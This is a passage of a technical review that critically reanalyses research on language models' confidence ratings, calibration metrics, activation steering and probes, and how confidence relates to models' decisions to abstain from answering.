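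On MATH, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, while Miao and Ungar state factors of 4 to 7. The corrected rating gets its information about accuracy from an external probe, whose prediction could be used directly without steering the model. The experiment shows that steering can make a model state a suitable number, but the model has not learned to read its own accuracy signal.

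### Lower ratings or better discrimination

Lowering every rating by the same amount can greatly improve calibration without helping anyone find the wrong answers. Recalibrating ratings after the fact has the same limitation. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used a rising step function to map ratings to accuracy, which cut ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The original ratings had AUROCs of only 0.53–0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for calibrated log-probability confidence. Rescaling that preserves the order of the ratings can't close that gap.

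The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Ghosh and colleagues split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here the calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and p is the model's overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence levels. The models got 28% of 842 questions right, and the ratings had an ECE of 0.033 and a resolution of 0.032. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE (0.068) but twice the resolution (0.064) and a better Brier score (0.147 compared with 0.171). The ratings had a low ECE mainly because, after rescaling, they stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

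Zhao and colleagues didn't report AUROC, but their ECE and Brier scores for Llama on PopQA suggest a similar trade-off. Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Because steering didn't change the answers, p(1 − p) stayed the same, so the stronger steering probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

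Miao and Ungar's method is more promising in this respect because it adjusts the rating for each question separately. For Mistral, the average gap between a question's rating and the share of its sampled answers that were right fell from 40 percentage points to 9. But if a model fails most of the problems, rating them all low would also shrink this gap substantially. An AUROC for the corrected ratings would show how much of the improvement comes from distinguishing between questions.

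Training can change which answers get high confidence ratings. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training moved wrong answers with low underlying confidence from high ratings to low ones, rather than lowering all ratings uniformly.

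## Steering a model's confidence changes whether it abstains

A model that overstates its confidence in its ratings could still act on its internal confidence, for example by declining questions when it is unsure. In the contrast task, Qwen's abstentions closely followed |LD|, but the experiment did not change the confidence signal, so it could not show that the signal influenced the decision. To test this, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues compared four models' behavior with and without the option to abstain, then altered one model's activations.

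The researchers took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and made them multiple choice, with one correct answer and three wrong ones that varied in how closely they resembled it. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its options included "Golden Gate". The researchers used 1,000 questions to calibrate the models' confidence and another 1,000 for the main experiment, which had four phases.

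| Phase | Can the model abstain? | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Record the model's confidence in its chosen answer |
| 2 | Yes, if no option seems clearly correct | Record whether it answers |
| 3 | Yes, with the same prompt as in phase 2 | Steer its activations |
| 4 | Yes, if its confidence is below a stated threshold | Vary the threshold from 0% to 100% |

They describe the results with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the language model forms some confidence C in its best answer. In the second, it compares C with a threshold T:

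P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

When C equals T, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The policy temperature, τ, sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering around that point. (It is unrelated to the temperature that rescales logits.) With a τ of 1 percentage point, the model would almost always abstain just below the threshold and almost always answer just above it. With a τ of 20 points, the shift would be spread over a wide range. The two-stage model describes behaviour, not where in the network either stage happens. Steering is meant to change C, and the instructions in phase 4 are meant to change T.

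### Measuring confidence before offering abstention

Once the model can abstain, it divides its probability among five options instead of four. Suppose it gives its best answer a probability of 0.6 when there are four options. If abstaining then takes half of the total probability, the best answer drops to 0.3, even though its probability relative to the other answers is unchanged. The low probability would then predict abstention simply because the five probabilities add up to 1. Measuring confidence in phase 1, before the model can abstain, avoids this problem.

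Measuring confidence in the same run as the decision can greatly understate how strongly the threshold in the instructions is related to abstention, because the measured confidence already reflects the instruction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues grouped GPT-4o's phase 4 trials by confidence and threshold. With confidence from the same run, abstention had a correlation of −0.91 with confidence and only 0.11 with the threshold. With confidence from phase 1, the correlations were −0.69 and 0.63.

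The drawback is that phase 1 confidence only approximates the signal present when the model decides, because a new prompt makes it compute everything again. The two are still similar, since GPT-4o's phase 1 answer remained its most probable real answer in 82% of phase 2 trials.

The researchers applied temperature scaling to each model's logits. The best temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek 671B, whose raw probabilities were extremely overconfident. The rescaled values predicted abstention much better than the raw ones. For GPT-4o, replacing the raw values with the rescaled ones raised pseudo-R², a measure of how much a set of predictors improves on having none, from 0.063 to 0.153. Both regressions included several control variables. The researchers suggest that calibration gives a better reading of the model's underlying confidence. A simpler explanation is that raw probabilities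 bunch together near 1, which makes their differences hard to use in a regression.

### GPT-4o's implicit threshold

In phase 2, the prompt said that some questions might have no correct option and told the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct one, although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, modestly higher than the 63.7% in phase 1, when it had to answer every question. Over 1,000 questions, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers than in phase 1, but also 337 fewer right ones.

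To test whether confidence predicted these abstentions, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of abstaining = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of abstaining to the probability of answering. Confidence comes from phase 1 and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o answered each question 20 times, with the options in a different order each time. The difficulty score is the share of those runs it got right, so a higher score means an easier question.

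The slope for confidence was −4.87, and the researchers put GPT-4o's indifference point, where it is equally likely to answer or abstain, at about 77% confidence. With difficulty held at its average, the rule becomes

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.87 × (0.77 − confidence)))

At 50% confidence, 4.87 × 0.27 is 1.31, which gives GPT-4o a 79% chance of abstaining. At 90% confidence, 4.87 × −0.13 is −0.63, and the chance is still 35%. The policy temperature is 1 ÷ 4.87, or about 20 percentage points.

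The 77% indifference point reported for GPT-4o may be wrong. The published coefficients reproduce the reported points for the other three models, but not this one. The regression on confidence alone has an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of magnitude 4.871, which puts the indifference point at 2.746 ÷ 4.871, or 56%. The chance of abstaining would then be 58% at 50% confidence and 16% at 90%. The evidence that confidence predicts abstention comes from the slope, which is the same in both calculations.

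Confidence was a much better predictor than question difficulty, how easily outside knowledge could be retrieved, or a set of ten numbers from a sentence-embedding model that summarise a question's topic and form. The retrieval measure came from searching Wikipedia and scoring how closely the text found there matched the question.

| Predictor of GPT-4o's abstention | Pseudo-R² on its own | Standardised effect with all predictors |
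|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.106 | 0.99 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 | 0.11 |
| Sentence embedding | 0.017 | 0.11 (strongest component) |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The standardised effect is how much the log-odds change, in absolute terms, when a predictor changes by one standard deviation. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o simply declines questions that are hard on average. They are weaker evidence against the other two explanations, because the measures were crude. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the 1,000 questions, and those 320 all received a score of zero. The ten embedding numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the full embeddings. Confidence also leaves a lot unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 out of a maximum of 1.

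The other models showed the same relationship between confidence and abstention, but with very different levels of caution.

| Model | Accuracy in phase 1 | Abstention rate in phase 2 | Accuracy when it answered | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

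### Steering Gemma 3 27B

The regressions show that confidence and abstention vary together, but something else could cause both. In phase 3, the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. They built the steering vector from phase 2 runs, following the common practice in steering research of taking a vector from the context where it will be used.

For each question, they calculated the margin between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining:

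margin = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining

From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took the 75 with the largest margins and the 75 with the smallest. They then chose 25 from each group so that the answers were spread evenly over the four option numbers. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining.

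The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the pre-answer position. The researchers scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector and multiplied it by up to 2. They then added or subtracted it at one layer at a time on 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30–40. The effect was largest at layer 31 of 62. Adding and subtracting the same vector moved abstention in opposite directions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect.

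Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. With the high-confidence steering, it answered an additional 59.5% of the questions and got about half of those right, twice the 25% expected from guessing. Steering towards low confidence had therefore made Gemma abstain on many questions it could answer.

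### The mediation analysis

Steering could reduce abstention by making the model more confident in its answers or more willing to answer at the same level of confidence. To separate these routes, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

They measured the confidence route by the net confidence shift, which compares a steered run with an unsteered run on the same question:

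net shift = change in the best answer's probability − change in the probability of abstaining

For the policy route, they fitted two curves relating the abstention rate to the best answer's probability, one for unsteered runs and one for steered runs. The gap between the curves is the policy shift. For example, if Gemma abstained on 40% of questions where its best answer had a probability of 0.35 without steering, but on 25% of them with steering, the policy shift would be −15 percentage points.

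The effect through each route is the product of two regression coefficients. One unit of steering increased the net confidence shift by 0.107, and each unit of net shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. The effect through confidence is therefore −0.55. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so the researchers attribute 67% of it to confidence. The policy route had an effect of −0.22, or 26% of the total. Steering also had a direct effect of −0.32 that went through neither confidence nor policy.

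These three effects add up to −1.09, a third more than the total, because the total comes from a regression on steering alone, while the parts come from one that includes the two intermediate variables. Logistic regression coefficients usually get larger when the regression includes other variables that predict the outcome. Suppose a model abstains with 10% probability on half of its questions and 90% on the other half, and an intervention raises the log-odds by 1 for every question. The probabilities become 23% and 96%, and the average rises from 50% to 60%. A regression that ignores the two types of question gives an increase of 0.39 in the log-odds, which matches the change in the average. A regression that distinguishes them gives the true increase of 1.

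The researchers add 67% and 26% and report that the two routes account for 93% of the effect. On the same scale, however, the direct effect of −0.32 is 39% of the total, not the remaining 7%. If each effect is instead divided by the sum of all three, −1.09, the confidence route accounts for about 50%, the policy route for 20% and the direct effect for 29%. The confidence route is still the largest, but by a smaller margin than in the reported figures.

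### Whether the result is built in

A more serious problem is that the net confidence shift is the change in the same margin that determines whether Gemma abstains. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than any of the four answers, that is, when the margin was negative. Any intervention that changes whether Gemma abstains must therefore change the margin's sign and produce a net "confidence" shift, even if it has nothing to do with confidence in the answer.

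Suppose the best answer to a question has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, which were Gemma's averages without steering. An intervention then adds 0.69 to the logit for "5", the abstain option, and changes nothing else. This doubles the option's weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so abstaining rises to 0.40 and the best answer falls to 0.30. The model now abstains, and the net confidence shift is −0.22. A mediation analysis would count this as an effect through confidence, although the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another have not changed.

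Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between changes in the best answer's probability and changes in the probability of abstaining, and interpreted it as a coordinated shift of confidence. But some negative correlation is inevitable because the probabilities must add up to 1. When they controlled for difficulty, about 71% of the effect still went through confidence. This control does not solve the problem, because the margin determines the decision on easy and hard questions alike. The estimated share is below 100% at least partly because the regression included the change in each question's margin but not its starting margin.

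Because the researchers selected questions by their margin over abstaining, the steering vector could represent an inclination to abstain as well as confidence. Their data suggest that the two can be distinguished. Activations from phase 1, when the prompt did not mention abstention, predicted Gemma's abstention in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence and stated confidence. The AUROC fell only to 0.75 when they controlled for the full distribution over the four answers. The activations therefore contain information that predicts abstention and that neither confidence measure captures.

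Other evidence partly answers these objections. The vector contrasts two groups of questions, all of which Gemma answered correctly, so it is not a simple contrast between answering and abstaining. The groups also differed in Gemma's confidence among the possible answers. In the high group, the best answer had about 73% of the probability not assigned to abstaining (0.64 out of 0.88), compared with about 40% in the low group (0.29 out of 0.73). The vector must therefore reflect some difference in confidence, or at least something that accompanies it.

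The confidence measure came from runs in which the model could not abstain, so the phase 2 results are not circular. They are only correlations, but they make it more plausible that the steering effect involves confidence. Kumaran later found that a direction taken before the prompt mentioned abstention also shifted abstention in Gemma 4.

Steering worked best in the middle of the network, but this result is less informative. It suggests that the vector did more than raise the final logit for "5", although an inclination to decline could also arise there, as the familiarity and refusal directions do in other Gemma models. A better test would check whether steering changes the best answer's share of the total probability on the four real answers. If the vector affects only the inclination to abstain, this share should stay the same.

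Phase 3 is therefore strong evidence that a direction in Gemma's activations controls whether the model answers, and moderate evidence that the direction represents confidence. The mediation percentages add very little to this evidence.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the researchers varied the instructions and left the activations alone. They told the model to silently estimate the probability that an all-knowing judge would mark its answer correct, then give the answer if the estimate was above T% or output "5" to ask for advice if it was below. The model had to reply with a single digit, so it could not work out the estimate in writing. The researchers ran every question at eleven values of T from 0 to 100.

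GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its phase 1 confidence was higher. The standardised effects were similar, at 1.03 and 1.09. Adding confidence to a regression that already included the threshold raised pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241. Each 10-point increase in the threshold also made the answers GPT-4o gave about 1.1% more accurate.

From the regression coefficients, the researchers calculated the threshold at which each model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

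indifference threshold = shift + scale × confidence

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. At 80% confidence, it would answer at any threshold below 80 and abstain at any threshold above it. GPT-4o's indifference threshold at 80% confidence is −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46, so it tends to abstain at a threshold of 60 even though its confidence is well above that. At 60% confidence, its indifference threshold is only about 10. Below 54% confidence, the indifference threshold is negative, so GPT-4o tends to abstain even at a threshold of zero, where following the instruction would mean answering.

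| Model | Shift | Scale | Policy temperature | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 31.0 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 16.6 | 54 |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 39.3 | 76 |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 29.3 | 67 |

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues interpret a scale of 1.80 to mean that GPT-4o gives its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold. But the scale also depends on how they calibrated confidence. A higher calibration temperature would bring the confidence values closer together, so the same behaviour would produce a larger scale.

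The indifference thresholds in the table are misleading because they leave out the regression's difficulty term, which makes DeepSeek seem to follow the instruction almost perfectly. Leaving out the term amounts to assuming a difficulty score of zero, the score of a question that GPT-4o never got right. At the average score of about 0.65, the published coefficients give thresholds of about 43 for GPT-4o, 62 for Gemma, 96 for DeepSeek and 70 for Qwen. At 80% confidence on a typical question, DeepSeek is therefore too willing to answer, and the other three are too cautious. DeepSeek also had the highest policy temperature, so its decisions changed only gradually with either confidence or the threshold.

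With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third at higher thresholds. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention at that threshold. It differed only slightly from the original, with "should your confidence be above" in place of "if you are more than". Because they selected the prompt for its response to the highest threshold, the size of the threshold effect in Gemma is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. They did not select it for a link between confidence and abstention, so that result is more trustworthy, but it was small. Adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised Gemma's pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

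The researchers argue that the instructions mainly change the threshold rather than the underlying confidence, since phase 1 confidence still predicts abstention at every threshold. But phase 1 confidence was measured in an earlier run, so it cannot show whether the new instructions altered the confidence the model formed in phase 4, only that the two measures of confidence are still related. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions might also have some effect on confidence.

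They also suggest that the models follow different rules because they implicitly weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, with GPT-4o treating a wrong answer as worse than an unnecessary abstention. The experiment could not test this because it did not vary the penalty for errors.

### Why the pre-answer position matters here

Phase 3 steered Gemma at the colon after "Answer". When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered the same model at the same position in their trivia experiments, its confidence ratings did not change. The most likely explanation is that in phase 3 Gemma can already compare the listed options at this colon, whereas a trivia question has no options to compare.

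This is an interpretation, since neither study directly compared the two kinds of question, but several results fit it. In phase 1, linear probes at the colon predicted log-probability confidence with an R² of up to 0.58 and stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.39, compared with about 0.2 for stated confidence in the trivia experiments. Probes at the last token of the question, before the options appeared, could predict neither. In the trivia experiments, steering the last token of the answer changed the rating but steering the first did not, as expected if the evaluation depends on having the full answer.

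Another, simpler difference between the experiments is the position at which the model responds. The model chooses between answering and abstaining at the colon itself, so any change to that choice must appear in the vector there by the final layer. It gives a confidence rating at a much later position, and the colon can influence that rating only if later tokens attend to the colon. Steering at the colon might therefore affect abstention even if Gemma formed its confidence the same way for both kinds of question.

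### Stated confidence as a second predictor

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also tested whether the confidence ratings the models stated after phase 1 could predict abstention. In all four models, stated confidence and log-probability confidence together predicted abstention better than either did alone. For GPT-4o in phase 2, pseudo-R² was 0.153 with log-probability confidence, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both, all with the control variables included. For DeepSeek in phase 4, adding stated confidence raised pseudo-R² by only 0.002.

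The researchers suggest that abstention draws on two kinds of confidence, one tied to producing the answer and another tied to evaluating it. They say this is consistent with second-order confidence but doesn't prove it. Two noisy measurements of a single quantity would also each add predictive power to the other. But if both measured only the model's chance of being right, the one that better separates right answers from wrong ones should generally predict abstention better. In Gemma, stated confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 versus 0.63), yet it predicted abstention better (pseudo-R² 0.175 versus 0.143).

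## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or commitment

Results from Gemma 3 27B suggested that stated confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness, and Kumaran tested whether this holds generally. If a rating estimates how likely an answer is to be right, it should predict abstention only to the extent that it predicts correctness. If it predicts abstention much better than that, it may instead reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which Kumaran calls commit-readiness.

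### Answering first and deciding later

The design comes from experiments on rodents. An animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a reward that arrives after a variable delay or gives up and starts a new trial. Researchers treat its willingness to wait as a measure of confidence. With a language model, Kumaran could measure confidence separately from the decision to give up.

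The model first answers a question. In a separate run, it is given the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using the same ten phrases as in the earlier experiments. In a third run, it is given the question and answer again and chooses "A" to show the answer to a fictitious user or "B" to abstain by saying "I don't know". The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and advice to be cautious, while a neutral version leaves both out. The first two runs don't mention abstention, and the third doesn't include the rating. In the four-phase experiment of the previous section, abstaining was a fifth option alongside the four answers.

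Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro without reasoning first, and also gave ratings from 0 to 100. The reasoning models Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B, along with the same Qwen model with reasoning turned on, took these tests and two harder ones, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which has free-form answers. In every combination of model and test, the model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

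### The decision–truth gap

To compare the two uses of a confidence signal, Kumaran defines

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model showed has higher confidence than one it withheld. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's phrase ratings had an AUROC of 0.796 for abstention but only 0.533 for correctness, a gap of 0.263. On the same test, log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.635 for abstention and 0.663 for correctness, a gap of −0.028.

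The gaps for all the models that answered without reasoning are below. Some figures differ slightly because Kumaran calculated them on slightly different sets of questions.

| Model and test | Phrase ratings | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
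| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The neutral prompt gave similar gaps, even though it cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. In the reasoning models, the gap for ratings was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The average gap for ratings was also +0.16 over all 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. The average gap for log-probabilities, over 23 combinations, was indistinguishable from zero. The 46 combinations provide somewhat less evidence than 46 independent results would, because the same answers and ratings appear under both abstention prompts.

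Averaged over the eight rows of the table, phrase ratings and log-probabilities predicted abstention equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.73 each. Phrase ratings were worse at predicting correctness, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.71 for log-probabilities. So in these models, the gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness is larger for phrase ratings because they track correctness poorly.

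In the reasoning models, ratings predicted abstention better than log-probabilities did. The near-zero gap between how well log-probabilities predicted correctness and how well they predicted abstention is less informative in these models, because log-probabilities sometimes predicted neither. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, their AUROC was 0.54 for correctness and 0.51 for abstention.

### Why a gap proves little by itself

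Ratings can predict abstention better than correctness even if they are only a noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates four answers 90, 70, 50 and 30 and withholds every answer rated below 60. The ratings then predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers rated 90 and 50 are right and the other two are wrong, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. Explaining this gap of 0.25 doesn't require a separate readiness to commit.

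When a model applies a strict threshold to a signal, the signal's AUROC for abstention is always 1, so the gap between that and its AUROC for correctness grows as the signal gets worse at tracking correctness. Kumaran acknowledges that a gap is consistent with two accounts of the rating. In the noisy-estimate account, the rating is evidence about correctness plus noise. In the commitment account, it also has a component that affects whether the model shows its answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

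### Removing what ratings share with log-probabilities

To separate these accounts, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence. For each model and test, he fitted a straight line predicting the rating from log-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction:

residual = rating − (a + b × log-probability confidence)

If the line predicts a rating of 0.70 and the model gives 0.85, the residual is +0.15. Kumaran expected this residual to predict neither abstention nor correctness if the noisy-estimate account is right, and to predict abstention but not correctness if the commitment account is right.

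The residuals of the phrase ratings predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but their median for correctness was about chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from log-probability confidence what it shared with the phrase ratings, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). These results match the commitment account, although the strength of the effect varied greatly. On SimpleQA, the residuals kept 90% of the phrase ratings' above-chance ability to predict abstention in Gemma 4, but only 17% in GPT-4o.

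However, the noisy-estimate account implies that the residual won't predict abstention, as Kumaran claims, only if the noise affects the rating but not the later decision. In his version of the account, the model abstains when the noisy rating itself falls below the threshold, so the noise affects both. If the evidence for two answers merits a rating of 60, which is also the threshold, and noise moves one rating to 70 and the other to 50, the model shows the first answer and withholds the second. With normally distributed noise that varies as much as the evidence, and a model that withholds half its answers, the noise alone would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83.

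The analysis therefore supports the narrower conclusion that ratings and abstention share a factor that log-probability confidence does not capture and that poorly predicts whether the answer is right. This factor could be a readiness to commit or a faulty estimate of correctness that influences both.

Some of the residuals had an AUROC for correctness below 0.5, such as 0.41 for Gemma 4's phrase ratings on SimpleQA. Kumaran treats this reversal as particularly strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but it is at least partly an artefact. Models use only a few distinct ratings, and among answers with the same rating, the residual depends only on the log-probability term that the formula subtracts. More probable answers, which are more often right, therefore get lower residuals. The extreme case is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where almost 99% of the numerical ratings were 100. Their residual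 had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to 1 minus the 0.79 for log-probability confidence.

The artefact also lowers the residual's AUROC for abstention, so it cannot explain why that AUROC was above chance. Regressions that included log-probability confidence and both kinds of rating separately support the finding about correctness. Log-probability confidence alone accounted for 42–87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the ratings' separate contributions had a median of 2%.

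### The decision in the post-answer activations

If one internal state influences both the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain, it might be detectable before the prompt mentions abstention. Kumaran looked for it at the post-answer position, where earlier interventions in Gemma 3 had changed confidence ratings. He gave Gemma 4 a prompt containing the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, then saved the activations at the next token, which marks the end of the turn. He trained one linear probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict whether the model abstained in the later run.

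On 2,000 SimpleQA questions, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. The two ratings and log-probability confidence together predicted correctness about as well as the correctness probe did, but predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about the decision that is absent from the three confidence measures.

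Gemma 3 gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness. Kumaran reports that the decision probe for Gemma 3 beat the three measures combined by nearly 0.30. That margin seems too large, because phrase ratings alone predicted Gemma 3's abstentions with an AUROC of 0.79, so the margin should be at most about 0.16.

A probe can predict, before the abstention prompt, whether Gemma will show or withhold its answer. This is partly expected. The prompt adds the same instructions every time and Gemma gives its most probable response, so the decision can vary only with the question, the options and the answer, all of which are available at the post-answer position. The experiment shows that this information is already in a form that a linear probe can read.

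As a control, Kumaran also trained probes at the last token of the question. These predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68, so he concludes that most of the signal emerges after the model has answered. But that token comes before both the options and the answer, so part of the signal could emerge while the model reads the options.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) reports similar probes in medical models that read images as well as text. At the last prompt token, the probes predicted whether a model would answer or abstain, with AUROCs of about 0.90 to 0.99. On one of the two datasets, changing the order of the options changed how often the model abstained, so the probes may partly have detected how the prompt displayed the abstention option. Kumaran's probes avoid this problem because they read activations from a prompt that does not mention abstention.

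The decision and correctness probes in Gemma 4 had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. The angle alone is weak evidence, as it was for the accuracy and rating directions that Miao and Ungar compared. Gemma 4 also abstained on 14% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so the decision and correctness labels were themselves barely correlated.

Kumaran also found that the decision probe's weighted sums fell into two distinct clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 abstained. He interprets this as a nearly categorical signal to commit or abstain, rather than a graded one. The clusters may exaggerate the separation. He describes testing the probes on held-out questions to calculate the AUROCs, but doesn't describe doing so for this analysis, and a probe with thousands of weights can easily separate the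 examples used to train it.

### Steering with the rating-specific direction

Kumaran steered Gemma 4 to test whether the signal influences the decision. He built a rating vector by taking the average post-answer activations for the 100 answers with the highest phrase ratings and subtracting the average for the 100 with the lowest. He built a log-probability vector the same way from the answers with the highest and lowest log-probability confidence. The two vectors were partly aligned (cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 at layers 31–40), so steering with the full rating vector would also have moved the model along the log-probability direction.

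To prevent this, he removed the overlap:

rating-specific vector = rating vector − its projection onto the log-probability vector

Suppose the log-probability vector points due east and the rating vector has length 1, with an eastward part of 0.4 and a northward part of 0.92. Subtracting the rating vector's projection onto the log-probability vector leaves only the northward part. Kumaran also did this with the two vectors swapped to get a log-probability-specific vector.

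He added or subtracted each vector at the last token of the abstention prompt, one layer at a time, on 200 questions not used to build the vectors. He scaled each vector to 12% of the length of the residual stream vector, which was the smallest strength with reliable effects and twice the highest strength that Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used to shift abstention in Gemma 3.

Steering at layers 31–40 with the rating-specific vector raised abstention when directed towards low confidence and lowered it by a smaller amount when directed towards high confidence. The second effect may be smaller because abstention had little room to fall, since Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of the full question set. The log-probability-specific vector also changed abstention. Kumaran shows the sizes of these shifts only in a graph.

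The unsteered comparison, the held-out questions and the removal of the overlap all make the result more credible. But Kumaran does not report steering with random vectors of the same length. This matters because the clearest effect was an increase in abstention, which disrupting the model might also cause. Abstention decreased under high-confidence steering, which suggests that disruption isn't the whole explanation, but the decrease was small.

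The rating-specific vector could still carry some of the model's evidence about the answer after its overlap with the log-probability vector is removed, because that evidence could also lie along other directions. The result is therefore moderate evidence that activations related to the rating can influence abstention, and weaker evidence that this influence is unrelated to correctness.

Gemma 3 fits the idea of two separate signals less well. Its rating and log-probability vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at the layer where the decision was easiest to read. Kumaran didn't try the same steering on Gemma 3, because what was left of the vectors after removing so much overlap would have been hard to interpret.

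### Whether the shared state is a readiness to commit

In these experiments, a model's stated rating cannot cause its later decision about whether to abstain, because the abstention prompt doesn't include the rating. Kumaran makes the weaker claim that the rating and the decision draw on a shared internal state. The steering experiment showed that steering along a direction derived from ratings affects abstention. It did not test whether steering along that direction, or along the decision probe's direction, changes Gemma 4's ratings.

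The shared state could also be partly a product of the prompts. A model gives its rating and its decision after reading an answer labelled as its own, while log-probability confidence comes from the run in which it chose that answer. Ratings and decisions might therefore share influences that log-probabilities lack simply because they follow similar text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They held the answers and ratings from five open models fixed and found that changing how they measured each score also changed how the two kinds of confidence compared. Measuring the answer's probability within the rating prompt as well would help rule out this explanation.

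Log-probabilities are also an imperfect stand-in for evidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues could confirm the link between the two only for simple visual and memory tasks. Reasoning models' logits saturate once they state an answer, so Kumaran usually cut off their reasoning at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer. Ratings still predicted correctness better than these log-probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where he could compare them. The ratings kept a median of 87% of their ability to predict abstention after the log-probabilities and actual correctness were removed from them, but much of the model's evidence probably remained in the ratings because the log-probabilities captured it so poorly.

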